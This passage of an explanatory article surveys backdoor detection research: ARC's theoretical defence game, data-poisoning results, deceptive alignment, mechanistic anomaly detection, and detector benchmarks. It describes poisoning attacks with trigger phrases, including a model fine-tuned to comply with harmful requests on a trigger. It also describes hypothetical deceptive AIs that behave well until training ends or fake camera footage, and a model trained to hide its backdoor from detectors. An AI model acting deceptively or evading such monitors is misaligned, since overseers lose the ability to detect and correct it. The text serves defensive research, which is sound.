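Even on the favourable count, training doesn't reduce ε enough for the proven guarantee. If no fault appears in 20d examples, ε is probably below 0.15/d, but the voting defence is only guaranteed to beat chance when ε is below about 0.033/d. ARC's argument gives the right order of magnitude but doesn't determine the constants.

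### What a constant number of poisoned documents means for distance

The argument fails if an attacker controls some of the training data, because training on the attacker's examples rewards the misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that an attack using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, varying the model size, the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned documents, with three runs of each combination.

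Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes.

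A limit on the attacker's share of the data therefore protects small models better than large ones. Suppose an attacker can supply 0.001 per cent of the training text. For the 600-million-parameter model, that is about 71 documents, and even 100 were too few in the experiments. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it is about 1,550, several times more than the attack needs.

To relate this to the game, suppose first that D is the training distribution, including the poisoned documents, and that the backdoored model differs from a clean one on every poisoned document. Then ε is 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. ε falls by the same factor as the number of parameters rises, so if d equals the number of parameters, dε is about 21,000 for both models. The guarantee requires dε to be well below 1, so it doesn't apply to either model.

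If D instead contains only ordinary text without the phrase, ε can be close to zero. But then the trigger can't be drawn from D, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The theory therefore doesn't apply to this attack under either choice of D.

The result also holds for attacks that do something other than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

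Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed in the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

ARC studies backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for an AI system that works out what its training rewards and behaves well until it sees signs that training is over. ARC matches the parts of the two problems as follows.

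| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The inputs used in training |
| Original function f | A model that behaves well everywhere |
| Backdoored function f* | A model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training |
| Trigger x* | An input on which that model misbehaves |

Detection at run time suits this problem because a developer can monitor a model while people use it. But ordinary training, not an attacker, produces the faulty model, so the analogy treats training as the adversary. ARC describes the basic difficulty as a choice between an adversary with no restrictions, who always wins, and one whose restrictions may be unrealistic.

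Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy. A deceptive model would misbehave when it concluded that it was no longer in training, and there is no reason for those occasions to be random. The voting defence works by relearning the function from fresh inputs that probably avoid the trigger, so it may rely on the trigger being random.

Relearning could also recreate the fault. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training new models on its outputs might produce more deceptive models, and a majority vote among them would not help. Other ways of replacing a strange function with a more normal one have a similar problem. ARC notes that deceptive reasoning may count as normal by many such standards, for instance because planning towards a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than following many separate rules. Christiano and colleagues think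 even distance-weighted sampling, which they prefer to voting, may have similar problems.

They expect defences based on mechanism to do better. A deceptive model needs some internal process for concluding that training is over. This process would be active on the trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs, so a defender who could recognise it would not need the trigger to be random. Few such defences exist so far. The depth check for decision trees is one, but nobody has a counterpart for large networks.

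ARC suggests that a record of how training produced a network's weights might also help, by revealing what is hidden in the finished weights. Similarly, in the attack on general circuits, a defender who had the attacker's original key could calculate the right answer on x' and compare it with the one received.

ARC also proposes changing the game to fit the problem better. A learning algorithm could produce the original function, instead of the attacker choosing it freely. The attacker could choose the trigger, provided it met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Or the attacker could have limited computing time, or have to show the defender every step of its computation.

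### Harmless novelty

Researchers call the broader problem mechanistic anomaly detection. The task is to notice when a model that usually behaves well for known reasons produces an answer for a different reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by former ARC researcher Dávid Matolcsi, questions whether anyone can usefully define "a different reason".

The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond while cameras watch the vault. In every training example, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the AI steals it and makes the cameras show a false picture. A detector should flag that the usual explanation for the picture no longer holds.

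Matolcsi then supposes that a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and that the AI builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The camera footage is accurate, but the explanation for it involves technology that never appeared in training. It is hard to see why a detector would flag the false picture and not this one. Matolcsi expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, while others at ARC expect them only in stranger cases.

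A deceptive model could also escape detection if its reasons never change. For example, it might behave well in training in order to gain power later, then betray its developers for the same reason.

The game avoids these difficulties because the right answer is whatever f gives. ARC often studies a case with the same advantage, in which developers train a fast model to match a trusted but slow one. The fast model's answer is anomalous when the slow model would have answered differently, and the detector has to recognize this without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that the trusted model helps much in practice. The trusted model's reasoning may have nothing in common with the fast model's, as when one chess program searches every line of play and another picks good moves without searching.

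For the general case, ARC has proposed testing how fragile a deception is. If the AI did only half of its tampering, one camera might show the diamond and another an empty vault, whereas half of an honest defence would at worst let the robber take the diamond. But if the robber is also tampering with cameras, half of an honest defence would leave some cameras unprotected, and the test would wrongly flag the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC has no solution to this yet.

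### ARC's direction in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal post by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme. That part is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

ARC now works mainly on estimating from a model's weights how often the model will misbehave. With sampling alone, n answers that are all good show only that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. ARC wants to make its estimates without ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

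The post illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and -1 if it has an odd number. If the scores of 1,000 random numbers add up to 40, sampling would put the average for all the numbers at 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts only for the numbers already checked, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the starting assumption is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and ARC hopes that in such cases there is always further structure to discover that would correct it.

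ARC plans to record such structure as training creates it, because it might be hard to find afterwards if the network is obfuscated. ARC would then use the record to better estimate how often the model fails catastrophically, and train the model to lower that estimate. So far, ARC has a method for one simple type of network that estimates the average output on random inputs with less computation than sampling, when averaged over possible weights. The problem remains largely unsolved for trained networks and real-world inputs.

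Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. The riskiest assumption is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it. Christiano thinks this assumption is probably false. If the approach fails, ARC may well know within 6 to 12 months.

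### A detector that samples nearby networks

Christiano also writes that there is currently no way to tell from a model's activations, the values it computes internally, that it has failed. Experiments on planted backdoors look more encouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that needs the trained network and a small set of trusted inputs, but no training data.

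The detector makes many slightly altered copies of the network by taking small, partly random steps in its weights. The steps favour weights that stay close to the trained ones and still do well on known data. For each copy, the detector records the loss, a measure of error, on every trusted input and on the new input. The new input has no known label, so the detector uses the original network's answer instead. It then checks how closely the loss on the new input rises and falls with the losses on the trusted inputs, and flags the new input if the correlation is low.

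For example, a network may recognise aeroplanes by their wings. Damaging its wing detector then raises the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes at once. A picture that the network labels "aeroplane" only because of a trigger patch depends on other weights, so its loss changes separately. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, because normal testing would otherwise expose it. They acknowledge that the separation is never perfect.

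The method is practical and resembles distance-weighted sampling, but it differs in two important ways. It samples networks with similar weights, which don't always behave similarly, and it compares patterns of loss instead of checking whether the sampled networks give a different answer. It has not been proven to work against every attacker.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, and scored it by the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

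(reduction in attack success - loss of ordinary accuracy + 1)/2,

where a negative reduction or loss counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95 to 5 per cent and lowers ordinary accuracy from 93 to 90 per cent scores (0.90 - 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. An ordinary input that the detector wrongly rejects counts as an error.

Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the best version of the detector averaged 0.93, and two other versions scored 0.91 and 0.89. The best existing method, STRIP, averaged 0.83. When the detector could examine all the test inputs together, its average rose to 0.97, probably because triggered inputs resemble one another.

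These scores use the rejection threshold that gives the highest rating for each detector. An office would have to choose the threshold before it knew which inputs were triggers, so it could do worse.

Performance also dropped sharply when the attacker poisoned less of the data. At 0.1 per cent, the detector scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the way defences are scored, because even a perfect defence can score no higher than 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30 per cent of the time.

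On language models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random triggered input a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. In one test, the model gave a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The detector scored 0.98, while the best of four activation-based methods scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods, the detector scored 1.00 and the best activation-based method scored 0.91.

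Even an excellent detector can raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that, for example, 5 per cent of trusted inputs exceed it. If one input in a million is a trigger, the office would investigate about 50,000 harmless inputs for each trigger. This problem doesn't show up in the game because half of its deals are tampered with. The detector is also slower than methods that run the model once, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster method has flagged.

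### Mixed results on language models

Earlier experiments were less successful. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb, such as one that produces systematic arithmetic mistakes, when it contained a name like Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to identify the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

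No detector worked well for every model and task. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, both in a setting where it could also use the unlabelled test questions. Arithmetic was generally easier than other subjects. On Llama, average scores for the non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

Detection was usually easier when every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, probably because the detectors could recognise the name instead of the faulty reasoning.

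These models fit the game poorly because the faulty rule applies to a whole group of names, not to a few rare inputs. They are closer to the cases mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to handle, in which the unusual reasoning may be common and may even give the right answer.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. Only about 20 per cent of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that good results on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones.

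They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. In the game, the attacker always knows the detection strategy, so a high score against a fixed list of attacks is much weaker evidence than a win rate in the game. The results of Lyons Keenan and colleagues are limited in the same way, because their obfuscated language model was trained to deceive detectors that read activations, not one that compares losses across altered copies of the network.
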